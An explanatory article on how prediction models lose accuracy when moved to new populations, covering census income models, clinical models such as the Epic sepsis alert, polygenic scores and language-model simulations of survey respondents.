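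## Does what a model learned about one group of people hold for another?

Two populations can differ in their mix of people or in how people's traits relate to their outcomes. Weighting can correct for a different mix but not for different relations, as the tram line survey showed. Researchers disagree about which difference reduces a model's accuracy more when it is used on a new population. If the mix is the main problem, a hospital or statistics office can often correct the model with records it already has. Otherwise, someone has to find out how traits relate to outcomes in the new population.

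A camera image shows most of what a driver needs to choose a path, but a table with someone's age, job and schooling leaves out much of what determines their income. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) argue in *Retiring Adult* that even the best possible model would therefore make many errors. The missing causes also vary from place to place, so two people with identical records can have different prospects in different states.

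### How to split a loss into two parts

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, describe a way to measure how much of a model's loss comes from each difference. It requires correct outcomes for some people in the target, though far fewer than training a new model would. Suppose a model has these error rates:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the source | 80% | 20% |
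| Share of the target | 20% | 80% |
| Error in the source | 10% | 30% |
| Error in the target | 15% | 40% |

The overall error is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% in the source and 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 40% = 35% in the target. To split the 21-point difference, Cai and colleagues compare the two places on a shared mix of people, in which each group's share is proportional to

p × q / (p + q)

where p is its share of the source and q its share of the target. Here both groups get 0.8 × 0.2 / 1 = 0.16, so the shared mix is half young and half old. The calculation then moves from the source to the target in three steps:

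1. Keep the source's error rates and change to the shared mix. The error rises from 14% to 20%.
2. Keep the shared mix and change to the target's error rates. The error rises from 20% to 27.5%.
3. Keep the target's error rates and change to the target's mix. The error rises from 27.5% to 35%.

The change of mix in steps 1 and 3 accounts for 13.5 points, and the changed relations in step 2 account for 7.5. With dozens of traits, there are too many groups to list, so the researchers estimate the weights with a classifier, as in importance weighting, but they weight both samples towards the shared mix.

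The split depends partly on the mix chosen for step 2. Changed relations would account for 6 points with the source's mix and 9 with the target's. Cai and colleagues found that their conclusions were not very sensitive to this choice in practice.

Step 2 also measures the change in errors, which can differ from the change in the relation. Suppose 70% of a group have health insurance in the source and 95% have it in the target. If a model predicts "insured" for all of them, its error falls from 30% to 5%, so a large change in the relation would count as an improvement.

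A loss from the mix isn't always repairable by weighting either. Cai and colleagues trained models to predict whether people had a job and tested them on the general population. When the training data merely had too many people aged 25 or under, weighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. When the data had nobody over 25, there was nothing to weight, and the researchers had to add people of all ages, which raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. (These were separate experiments, so they don't show that weighting is better than new data.)

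### Income across the United States

Ding and colleagues built Folktables, a software package that turns American census surveys into prediction tasks, with data from every state and Puerto Rico for 2014 to 2018. In the best-known task, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from ten traits, such as age and working hours. When the researchers trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, its accuracy varied widely and could be higher or lower than in the first state. The gap between its predictions for Black and white people also varied, even when they had adjusted the model to remove that gap in the state where it was trained.

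In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the same surveys to find out why. They applied the method of Cai and colleagues to many moves between places and years. The table gives six of the results. The last column, R², measures how closely many models' accuracies in the source and target follow a straight line, with 1 meaning a perfect fit.

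| Move | Outcome predicted | Accuracy lost (points) | Share of loss from changed relations | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | income | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| California to South Dakota | income | 9.9 | 65% | 0.50 |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | change of address | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | public health insurance | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| New York, 2010 to 2017 | public health insurance | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
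| California, mostly young to mostly old | income | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changed relations caused most of the loss in the moves between places. They caused over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 moves that lowered accuracy by more than eight points, including some that involved taxi rides and road accidents. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 80%.) The R² column adds to the earlier doubts about choosing a model by its home score. That score was a good guide when only the ages changed, but a poor one between California and Puerto Rico.

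This is strong evidence that weighting alone would not fix a model that has failed badly in a new place. It is weaker evidence about how often models fail, because the 169 moves were the ones with large losses. Relations also held up well across groups in five standard datasets. Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest group by sex and race, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women. It did nearly as well there as a model trained for the smaller group.

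### A missing question about English

The move to Puerto Rico shows how a relation can change between places. Liu and colleagues looked for the people whose predicted incomes differed most between the two places and found graduates in fields such as management and education. They suspected language was the reason, since those jobs depend on communication and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. When they added each person's English proficiency from the census, the loss fell from 10.3 points to about 2.

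In the terms used earlier for the Singapore junction, the extra input turned a concept shift into something close to a covariate shift. The model could learn how English ability relates to the outcome because some Californians speak little English. It could not have learned this from a survey of a state where everyone spoke fluent English, even if the survey had asked the same question.

Cai and colleagues saw the same effect when they hid people's education from a model. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more schooling. Putting education back raised the Maryland figure to 70%. Adding a question like this can cost much less than collecting enough local data to train a new model, but someone must work out which question is missing. Liu and colleagues found that adding English proficiency made no significant difference in South Dakota, although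 the model had lost almost as much accuracy there.

They also tried 22 training methods, including several designed to withstand shifts. None was consistently best, and those designed for shifts had no reliable advantage. Adding a little data from Puerto Rico helped more. Data on 250 Puerto Ricans from the group with the largest differences improved the models more than data on 250 chosen at random.

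### When the mix of outcomes changes

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, which assembles 15 prediction tasks from areas such as health care, finance and education, seems to support the opposite view. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) report in *INCONVENIENT* that it found an association between the loss in accuracy and label shift, a change in how common the outcomes are.

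The two findings are compatible, because label shift usually changes the relation between traits and outcomes as well. In the influenza example, an epidemic made a coughing patient far more likely to have the disease. If the method of Cai and colleagues is applied to the inputs, it could attribute the resulting errors to a changed relation, even though knowing the new frequency of influenza is enough to correct them. Some of the loss that Liu and colleagues attribute to changed relations may therefore be easy to repair, though the result with English proficiency suggests that adjusting for the new income frequency would not have been enough in Puerto Rico.

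A sample can also distort a relation that is the same everywhere. Suppose a certain illness affects 10% of the people in a town who exercise and 30% of those who don't. A clinic sees everyone who is ill, but only 10% of healthy exercisers and 60% of healthy non-exercisers, because doctors send many non-exercisers for check-ups. For every 1,000 exercisers and 1,000 non-exercisers in the town, the clinic's records contain 100 ill and 90 healthy exercisers, and 300 ill and 420 healthy non-exercisers. So 53% of the exercisers in the records are ill, compared with 42% of the non-exercisers, and exercise looks harmful. Weighting the two groups to match their shares of the town's population doesn't help, because the illness rate within each group is wrong.

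Rezaeimanesh and colleagues used 200 datasets to build about 15,500 training sets with distorted relations between variables, then tested the trained models on the original populations. They kept only the training sets that reduced performance by at least a fixed amount, so the benchmark shows how much training on a convenience sample can hurt a model's performance, but not how often it does.

### How models of people age

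Populations also change over time. Ding and colleagues trained a model on American data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and its accuracy fell slightly with each later year they tested, up to 2018. One cause could be the fixed threshold. As wages rise with inflation, more people with the same job and education cross it, so the right answer for the same input changes. In 1994, 76% of Americans earned less than $50,000, compared with 63% of the 2018 sample, which included only people with some work and income.

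The New York example in the table shows decay more clearly. A model trained on 2010 data to predict who had public health insurance had lost 6.4 points of accuracy by 2017. Only 13% of the loss came from changed relations, which is surprising because the Affordable Care Act widened access to public insurance in 2014. The new rules may have made some people's insurance easier to predict, and such changes don't add to the loss. The result suggests that an office reusing an old model in the same state should try weighting before it collects new outcomes.

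A change in a model's performance over time is easy to confuse with chance. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a network that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one institution. Its AUROC was 0.76 on patients from the first year of the pandemic and 0.67 on a second set that ran almost a year later. But the two periods overlapped, and a single split of the data can be unusually easy or hard, so they divided the first set in 200 different ways to see how much the score varied.

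### Predicting who recovers from schizophrenia

Medical researchers more often test a finished model on patients from elsewhere, which they call external validation, than split its loss into parts. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (*Science*, January 2024), Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues used five international trials of antipsychotic drugs, with four-week results for 1,513 patients, to predict which patients' symptoms would go into remission. The model could draw on 217 pieces of information, including psychiatric history and blood tests.

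They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of remissions and the share of non-remissions that the model predicts correctly. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Test | Average balanced accuracy | Results better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients used for training | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in a different trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Trained on four trials, tested on the fifth | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

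Two thirds of the fall from 0.72 to 0.54 happened within a single trial, so that part came from overfitting, in which a model learns chance patterns in its training sample. Moving to another trial lowered the score by six more points, which removed more than half of the model's remaining advantage over guessing.

Differences between the trials' patients may explain the second fall. The trials included teenagers, older adults and people in their first episode of illness, and remission rates ranged from 24% to 47%. However, Chekroud and colleagues found little evidence that models transferred even between the most similar trials. They also suggest that the data lacked important information, such as patients' social circumstances, or that results depended on each trial's procedures. A model trained on one trial can't learn the effect of a procedure that was the same for every patient in it.

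The fourth row of the table is evidence that a wider training set isn't enough. But there were only four trials, and later work suggests that the number of inputs was part of the problem. If none of 217 inputs were linked to remission, about 11 would still appear to be linked by chance at the usual 5% significance level. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* (2025) reports that predictions carried over to new patients after training on only 384 people with 33 informative inputs. When the researchers added many uninformative inputs, the predictions didn't carry over even after training on 1,414 people.

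*Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (2025) reports better transfer between two quite different groups, 594 people with established schizophrenia and 323 in their first episode of psychosis. Models that predicted remission after three months had a balanced accuracy of 62 to 69% in the group they were trained on and 64 to 66% in the other. They still did well with only eight or nine inputs. Some relations between patients' traits and remission therefore hold across groups, although a model that is wrong for about a third of patients helps a doctor only modestly.

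### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic records to hospitals, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues published an external validation of it in 2021. Cai and colleagues recount that the model did substantially worse than Epic had claimed. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across several external validations.

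Differences in recording practice can produce a range like that even when the patients are alike. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they already suspect sepsis, while nurses at another order it for everyone. At the first hospital, the mere presence of a result is a strong warning sign because it reflects a doctor's suspicion. A model trained there to rely on that sign will raise many false alarms at the second hospital, where the input has the same name but every patient has a result.

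*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the original model gave each input the same weight in every hospital. The second version, released in November 2022, is trained on local records and uses a more flexible type of model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This much better result is consistent with the case for local training, but the company also changed the type of model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from local data.

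The new version still performed very differently from one health system to another. It raised a great many alarms, and most were false. A model with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms, because the share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. About 47% of its alarms would be correct in a ward where 10% of patients develop sepsis, but only 14% in a ward where 2% do. The researchers recommend that each institution test the model on its own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts.

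### X-rays that give away the hospital

A network can also do well by recognising which hospital a patient is in. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions to test how well networks trained at some sites worked at others. They found that a network could identify the hospital from the image. Scanners differ in contrast and resolution, and hospitals use different metal letters to mark left and right.

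This gives the network a shortcut if pneumonia is more common at one hospital. Suppose a study takes equal numbers of X-rays from two hospitals, and 30% of the images from the first show pneumonia, compared with 2% from the second. A network that ignored the lungs and gave every image from the first hospital the same score, and every image from the second the same lower score, would have an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data but 0.50 within either hospital.

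Pooling data can therefore create a false clue as well as remove one. In the earlier example, kerb paint stopped being a useful clue when the training data covered more cities. Here, the hospital's identity helps a network predict pneumonia only when the training data includes both hospitals. Testing on a random split of the pooled images would not expose this shortcut, but testing on each hospital separately or on a third hospital would. A developer could also balance the data so that pneumonia is equally common at every hospital, which makes the hospital's identity useless for predicting it.

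### Polygenic scores and ancestry

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as height or the risk of heart disease, by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants:

score = sum over variants of (estimated effect × number of copies the person has)

Researchers estimate the effects from large samples in which most people have usually had European ancestry. The score tends to become steadily less accurate as a person's ancestry gets more distant from the sample's, even if the biology of the trait is the same in everyone.

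Part of the fall in accuracy comes from differences in how common each variant is. If a variant has frequency f and effect β, its contribution to differences between people is proportional to 2f(1 − f)β². A variant with a frequency of 40% in the sample and 5% in another population contributes 0.48β² in the sample and 0.095β² in the other population, about a fifth as much. Other variants may matter more in the second population, but a study can't estimate their effects well if they were rare in its sample.

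The rest is largely a missing-variable problem like the one with English. Most variants in a score predict the trait only because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that affects it. How often the two occur together depends on a population's history. Suppose the correlation between such a marker and the causal variant is 0.9 in the sample and 0.5 elsewhere. The marker then captures 0.81 of the causal variant's contribution in the sample and 0.25 elsewhere. Weighting the sample can't recover the difference if the sample contains almost nobody from the other population. Identifying the causal variants and recruiting people of more varied ancestry would both help, but diet, medical care and other surroundings could still change how well the score predicts the trait.

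### One broad model, local retraining or local checks

The case for one broadly trained model is strongest where no hospital has enough patients of its own, as with rare diseases. A model trained on many sites may also learn which relations are stable across them. A newer argument is that large language models may have picked up general facts about people from their training text. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues designed their benchmark to test whether such knowledge can outweigh a misleading sample.

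A small hospital can start using a broad model at little cost, but the model's average accuracy can hide poor results at that hospital. Ding and colleagues compared one income model for the whole United States with a separate model for each state. The state models were right for 82.8% of people and the national model for 81.7%, although each state model had far less data. The difference might shrink if the national model received the state as an input. It is small on average but could be much larger in a state where the inputs relate to income in unusual ways.

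Local retraining can learn those relations, including what a blood test indicates in a particular ward, but it requires outcome data that a small hospital may not have. A hospital with 5,000 admissions a year, 2% of them involving sepsis, has 100 cases a year to learn from, and the schizophrenia results show the risk of training a model with many inputs on few patients. An option that needs less data is to keep the broad model and adjust only its overall predicted risk to match the local rate. This corrects for a change in how common the condition is, but not for a change in what the inputs indicate.

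Retraining also becomes harder once a model is in use. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients who trigger an alarm would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the alarm leads to treatment that prevents half of those cases. In the new records, only 20 of every 100 such patients develop sepsis, so a model retrained on them may stop warning staff about patients the original alarm was helping. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received treatment because of an alarm and account for that treatment when retraining the model.

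Local validation before use needs fewer cases than retraining, because the hospital only has to measure the model's errors. If the model catches 80 of 100 sepsis cases, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points. After one month the same hospital would have about eight cases, and if the model caught six, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate would run from 35% to 97%. The hospital could instead test the model on a year of old records, which takes staff time but puts no patients at risk. Local validation is the most sensible requirement for most small hospitals, and a vendor or a group of similar hospitals could share the work. If the model fails the check, the hospital still has no working model.

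All of these options are difficult for a population that the data barely include. If 5% of the hospital's patients belong to such a group, the group may have five sepsis cases a year. Even if the model caught all five, its true detection rate for the group could be as low as about 48%. Several hospitals would need to pool their records for that group or recruit more patients from it. Liu and colleagues warn that collecting data from marginalised groups in this way raises ethical and privacy concerns, so the people whose predictions are least reliable may have to give up more privacy than others to improve them.

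## Can simulated people stand for a population that was not sampled?

Recruiting more people from an underrepresented group is slow and expensive, so some researchers instead tell or train a language model to answer as a particular person would. The resulting set of answers is called a simulated respondent. If the answers are accurate enough, a polling firm could study a population it has never questioned. But the model learned about people from its training text, which is also a sample. That text contains a great deal from some groups, very little from others, and nothing written after the developer collected it.

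### Three ways to make a simulated respondent

The simplest way to simulate a person is to describe their traits in the prompt. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early large language model, short descriptions of Americans and had it respond as those people might. They found that its political vocabulary resembled that of real people, and they asked human raters to tell the two apart (recounted in Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*). GPT-3's training text contained a great deal about American politics, so the study did not test the method on a population missing from the training data.

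Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,000 people in depth and used each interview to build an agent, a language model that acts as that person. The agents and the people then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and the people answered it again two weeks later. The agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did themselves. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their own answers after two weeks, an agent at that level matches 68% of that person's answers. The survey questions were held out, but every agent stood for someone the researchers had already interviewed, so the test did not cover new people.

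A third method is to train the model on human behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues did this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). To build their model, Centaur, they collected 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and rewrote them as text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the words that recorded each choice.

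The table shows how well Centaur predicted choices it had not trained on. Each figure is the typical probability that a model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the average negative log-likelihood that Binz and colleagues report.

| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
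| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three slot machines | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none tested |

The test in the first row holds out people, and the tests in the other rows hold out experiments. None holds out a population. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data lean heavily towards educated people in rich Western countries. They also included little information about participants' age, personality or social position, and they plan to add more. For now, a researcher can use Centaur to predict how people behave in a new experiment, but has little basis for using it to predict the behaviour of a group such as Kenyan pensioners.

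### What Centaur's critics found

The most direct criticism is that Centaur may predict choices without using the task description. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, and it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four. It also did better on all four when they replaced the instructions with an order always to press J, which a model that followed instructions would have obeyed. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still predicted better than the specialised models on two of the tasks.

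*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* describes a similar problem. One possible shortcut is to rely on people's tendency to repeat themselves. Suppose a participant presses the same key as last time on 80% of trials. A model that has learned only this habit, and has no information about the task, gives the actual choices a typical probability of 61%, which is close to Centaur's average.

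Centaur predicted significantly better with the original instructions than without them, so it makes some use of them. But the shortcut matters for an unsampled population because Centaur's main test supplies each participant's earlier choices, which aren't available for people who never took part.

In a harder test, Centaur continues from its own choices, as a driving model does in a closed-loop test. (Psychologists call this an open-loop simulation, the opposite of what the term means in driving.) Binz and colleagues ran three such tests. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur's average reward was 54.1 points and people's was 52.8, with almost the same spread. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) repeated this kind of test and found that Centaur predicted choices well, but that its generated behaviour differed systematically from people's. Agreement on a few summary statistics in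 three games is therefore weak evidence about other tasks.

Other critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. O'Grady (2025) reported in Science that Centaur could recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar outputs don't establish a similar process. The process matters for extrapolation, even if a pollster only cares about getting the right answers, because two models that agree on every tested population can disagree on a new one.

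Newer evidence also supports Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents designed experiments, ran each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and built theories from the results. The researchers then tested the theories on ten held-out human experiments, and report that such theories can generalise to people. This is a sensible use of a simulator because the human experiments can expose a bad theory. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also favours simulated participants, but says that researchers must keep checking them against held-out human data.

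### The case for simulated respondents

A language model can answer a questionnaire almost at once, without the fatigue that long ones cause in people. Hullman and colleagues list proposals to simulate groups that are hard to recruit, such as elites and small minorities, and people in the past. Researchers could also test twenty versions of a question on a model before paying to survey people with one.

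Simulated answers often agree with human averages. Hullman and colleagues cite two large comparisons with published experiments, in which simulated and human effects had correlations of about 0.85 and 0.5. The larger comparison covered 156 studies, and language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. These results are useful to someone who wants to know which of several messages will persuade the most people.

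Supporters can also point out that the realistic alternative to simulation is usually something less than a perfect survey, such as a five-year-old survey, a sample of students, or no data at all. A simulation that is clearly worse than new interviews can still be worth running if it is better than these. But to know whether it is better, someone has to measure its error in a population like the target.

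### Why the average is not enough

A simulation can give the right average and still be wrong about nearly everyone. Suppose half the people in a town would pay at most £3 for a ferry ticket and the other half at most £7. A simulation in which everyone would pay at most £5 has the correct average, but it predicts that nobody would buy a £6 ticket, when half the town would.

Simulated responses that vary too little can also mislead researchers who use them to plan experiments. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations, so if a simulation halves the standard deviation, the same difference between groups looks twice as large. A true effect of 0.2 would then appear to be 0.4, and a researcher who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it would recruit about 100 people per group instead of the 400 or so required.

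Simulated people often vary less in their behaviour than real people do. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Most of the studies compared their results with real data, but fewer than half explicitly assessed the variety of behaviour, and most of those that did found less variety than among people. Wu and colleagues call the typical simulated person an "average persona". In a game where players choose a number, for example, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people did but chose the others much less often.

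Total variation distance compares all the answers instead of only their average:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over answers of |share among people − share in the simulation|

The distance runs from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when the two groups have no answer in common. At 0.2, 20% of the simulated answers would have to change to make the shares match.

Figures in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) show why this is useful. The researchers gave Qwen3-235B, an open language model, varying amounts of information about real World Values Survey respondents and asked it to predict each person's view of immigration.

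| Answer | People (%) | Simulation with 12.5% of the profile (%) | Simulation with 25% of the profile (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.49 | 5.81 | 5.48 |
| Quite bad | 14.80 | 30.47 | 23.49 |
| Neither good nor bad | 35.71 | 21.97 | 23.32 |
| Quite good | 31.17 | 35.17 | 44.23 |
| Very good | 10.83 | 6.57 | 3.47 |

For the smaller profile, the distance is (1.68 + 15.67 + 13.74 + 4.00 + 4.26) / 2 = 19.7 percentage points, or 0.197. For the larger one, it is (2.01 + 8.69 + 12.39 + 13.06 + 7.36) / 2 = 21.8 points, or 0.218, so the extra information made the distribution worse.

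The average gives the opposite impression. With answers scored from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"), the people's average is 3.23, and the simulated average moves closer to it, from 3.06 to 3.17. The standard deviation wouldn't have revealed the problem with the smaller profile either, because it was 1.07 for both the people and the simulation. The simulation had too few answers in the middle, which raised the standard deviation, and too few at the extremes, which lowered it by about the same amount.

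### Better guesses about individuals, worse totals

In the same example, the share of individuals whose answers the model predicted correctly rose by about 9% while the overall distribution got worse. Wang and colleagues found that one improved while the other worsened in 26% of the steps they examined.

A model can predict individuals more accurately than another model but represent the population less accurately. Suppose 60% of people in every group prefer trains to buses, the other 40% prefer buses, and nothing in their profiles reveals who prefers which. A model that always answers "trains", the best guess for each person, is right about 60% of individuals, but its simulated population contains nobody who prefers buses. A model that answers "trains" at random 60% of the time and "buses" otherwise reproduces the 60/40 split, but is right about only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of individuals.

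Training or choosing a model for individual accuracy can therefore remove the variety that a survey is meant to measure. A good individual score, like the one in Park's study, isn't enough to show that the totals are right.

### The error floor

Wang and colleagues tested whether adding simulated people would help, using eleven language models and four questions on party preference, immigration, religion, and the collapse of a Chinese coffee company's share price. As they added simulated people, the total variation distance fell quickly, then levelled off at about 50 to 100 people. When they drew increasingly large samples of real answers instead, the distance kept falling towards zero.

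The error of any survey has two parts. Chance error shrinks as the sample grows, but systematic error doesn't. Suppose true support for a policy is 50%, and a simulation overstates it by 8 points on average. The typical total error is then

√(chance error² + 8²)

With 100 simulated people, the chance error is 5 points and the total error is 9.4. With 10,000, the chance error falls to 0.5 points, but the total error is still 8.0. A random sample of 39 real people also has a typical error of 8 points, so simulating 10,000 people is about as accurate as sampling 39 real ones. The usual formula would give the simulation a margin of error of about one point, which makes it look far more reliable than it is.

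The error floor depends on the model and on the information it receives. Without any profile, the distances in Wang and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.13 to 0.83, and larger models weren't consistently better. Profiles usually reduced the error, with diminishing returns. The most useful fifth of the traits held about half of the useful information, but identifying those traits required people's real answers to the question.

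These tests were also easier than simulating an unsampled population. Each profile contained dozens of facts about a respondent, and the model had to reproduce that same respondent's answers. A researcher with no local survey would have to invent the profiles or assemble them from census tables, which would add another source of error.

### Independent agents that choose the same answer

In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) examined the loss of variety when simulating a non-Western population. He built characters from the survey responses of 2,414 people in Turkey, ran each as an independent agent, and pooled their choices. In a separate run, he asked the model once for the distribution of choices across the whole population, a method called verbalized sampling. For example, the model might reply that 35% would complain, 30% would wait and 35% would leave.

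Across 20 runs, the independent agents chose the most popular answer 69% of the time on average, compared with 36% for the direct method. The agents agreed most when a scenario had one obviously sensible answer, but they could also agree on matters of taste. In a question about food, 96% made the same choice.

The average total variation distance between the two methods was 0.437. Both methods are simulations, so this figure shows that they disagree but not which is closer to real people. A test on a past Turkish election gives better evidence because the simulated votes can be compared with the official result. The largest party won 42.6% of the vote, but 88.0% of the simulated individuals chose it. The distance from the official result was 0.454.

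Özkan explains that the survey did not record what separated the voters. Supporters of two very different parties had similar values but differed in their identity and their view of the candidates. Without that information, a model that gives the most likely vote for each profile will assign nearly everyone to the larger party. The missing question about English in Puerto Rico is the same kind of gap.

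Two remedies failed. Raising the temperature setting, which makes a language model's wording more random, left the spread at about half the human level. Each agent varied a little more between runs, but the agents didn't differ more from each other. Adding a life story to each character worsened the match with the survey by 10 to 11 points on a 100-point scale.

### Asking for the distribution directly

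Özkan therefore proposes to model the distribution of answers first. The program requests the share of each answer, then assigns answers to characters to fit both those shares and the characters' profiles. This needs one request per scenario, however many characters are simulated.

He compared the direct method with real survey answers using three language models. The method reduced the total variation distance by about 0.07 to 0.10 compared with ordinary prompting, but it overcorrected, raising the simulated standard deviation from 40–56% of the human one to 126–137%. A further adjustment lowered it to 111% and slightly improved the match, so the method is promising but not yet well calibrated.

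*CrowdLLM* (Lin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) instead restores variety with a second, smaller model. A language model gives one reference answer, and the smaller model generates the personal beliefs that move each simulated person away from it. The paper reports more realistic variety in tests that included voting and product ratings. However, the smaller model still needs data on how people differ, and an unsampled population provides no such data.

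The direct method has a more basic weakness, which is that the model may be recalling a known result instead of predicting it. For the Turkish election, the method's distribution was only 0.051 from the official result, closer than the survey respondents' own reports of how they had voted. Özkan does not count this as a success, because the result was well known before the model's training ended and the model could have recalled it. Recall cannot help with an election that hasn't happened or a population that nobody has surveyed.

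Another of his tests is a reason for caution about claims that a model reasons from a person's circumstances. Changing a relevant detail in the prompt moved the average opinion by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but changing an irrelevant one moved it by 1.49. A researcher who tested only the relevant change would have taken the shift as evidence that the model understood the person's circumstances.

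The profiles did contain some real information. Characters built from five of a person's values predicted ten other attitudes better than characters built from demographic traits alone, by about three points out of 100. The gain is small, but recall of national totals can't easily explain it.

### People with little training text

The populations for which simulation would save the most effort often have the least text for models to learn from. Hullman and colleagues cite studies in which models were less accurate, or produced too little variety, for older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others underrepresented on the internet. In one large comparison, the share of main effects a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% when the experiments concerned sensitive topics such as race and gender.

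Much of the text about a group may also come from outsiders. In another study that Hullman and colleagues describe, researchers asked a model what it is like to have a certain identity. Its answers were often closer to what outsiders expected members of the group to say than to what members said. Adding more text by outsiders would make the model more fluent about the group without correcting its answers. People whose views don't fit their profile, such as a conservative who welcomes immigration, are hard to simulate for the same reason.

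Tests across countries show that the problem extends beyond a few small groups. Özkan cites a benchmark that combined 20 datasets from more than 130 countries, on which the best model scored about 41 out of 100. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which language models failed to predict the 2024 European Parliament elections and had particular trouble with differences between countries and languages. European countries produce plenty of text, so having a lot of text from a population doesn't guarantee accurate predictions about it.

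Turkey is a useful test outside the usual American setting, but it isn't an extreme one, because it has a large population, much online writing and published surveys. Good results there would be weak evidence that simulation would work for a rural community whose language rarely appears online.

### Opinions that have changed

A model's training text also ends at a certain date. If a scandal or a war causes a concept shift after that, the model will keep giving the old answers unless someone gives it the news.

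Özkan tested three models on attitudes that shifted in the General Social Survey between 2016 and 2022. He compared the predicted changes with the real ones using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the changes are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The models scored 0.46, 0.69 and 0.70. All three predicted the changes in views on marijuana and homosexuality fairly well but got the change in trust wrong.

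Cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of a change, so a model that predicted a tenth of every real shift would still score 1. The test also covered only three attitudes, and the 2022 answers may have influenced text that the models trained on. The test measures how well a model can reconstruct a known change, which is easier than predicting a new one. Özkan says a test on data from after the training cut-off is still needed.

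One way to keep a simulation current is to add recent news to the prompt. In *SOCIOVERSE2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) connect simulated households and firms to 21 sources of real-world information. They claim to have estimated economic indices, including consumer confidence, for periods after the model's training cut-off. This is the right kind of test for changes over time. But a national index is an average, so an accurate estimate would not show that the simulated households differ from each other as real ones do.

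### Two conditions for replacing people

Hullman and colleagues set out the conditions that must hold before a researcher can simply substitute simulated answers for human ones. The first is that the test questions must not have leaked into the model's training text. A model that has memorised a famous experiment will reproduce its result, but that is not evidence of how well it will do on a new experiment. Only one of the 53 simulation studies in a review had tested the model on new scenarios.

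Developers of the largest commercial models usually publish a training cut-off date but not the training text. A researcher can use a model with published training data, or test only on material that appeared after the cut-off. A researcher can also define a complete set of possible scenarios, such as every combination of players and payments in a game, and collect human answers for a random selection. The model's error on that selection is a fair estimate of its error on the whole set, even if it has memorised some of the set.

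The other condition is that the model's errors must be unrelated to what the researcher is studying. Suppose supporters of two parties each give £20 to charity on average. A simulation that estimates these averages as £22 and £18 gets the overall average right if the parties are equal in size, but it shows a £4 difference that doesn't exist. High accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. In one demonstration, labels from a language model were 90% accurate, yet the resulting estimate was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

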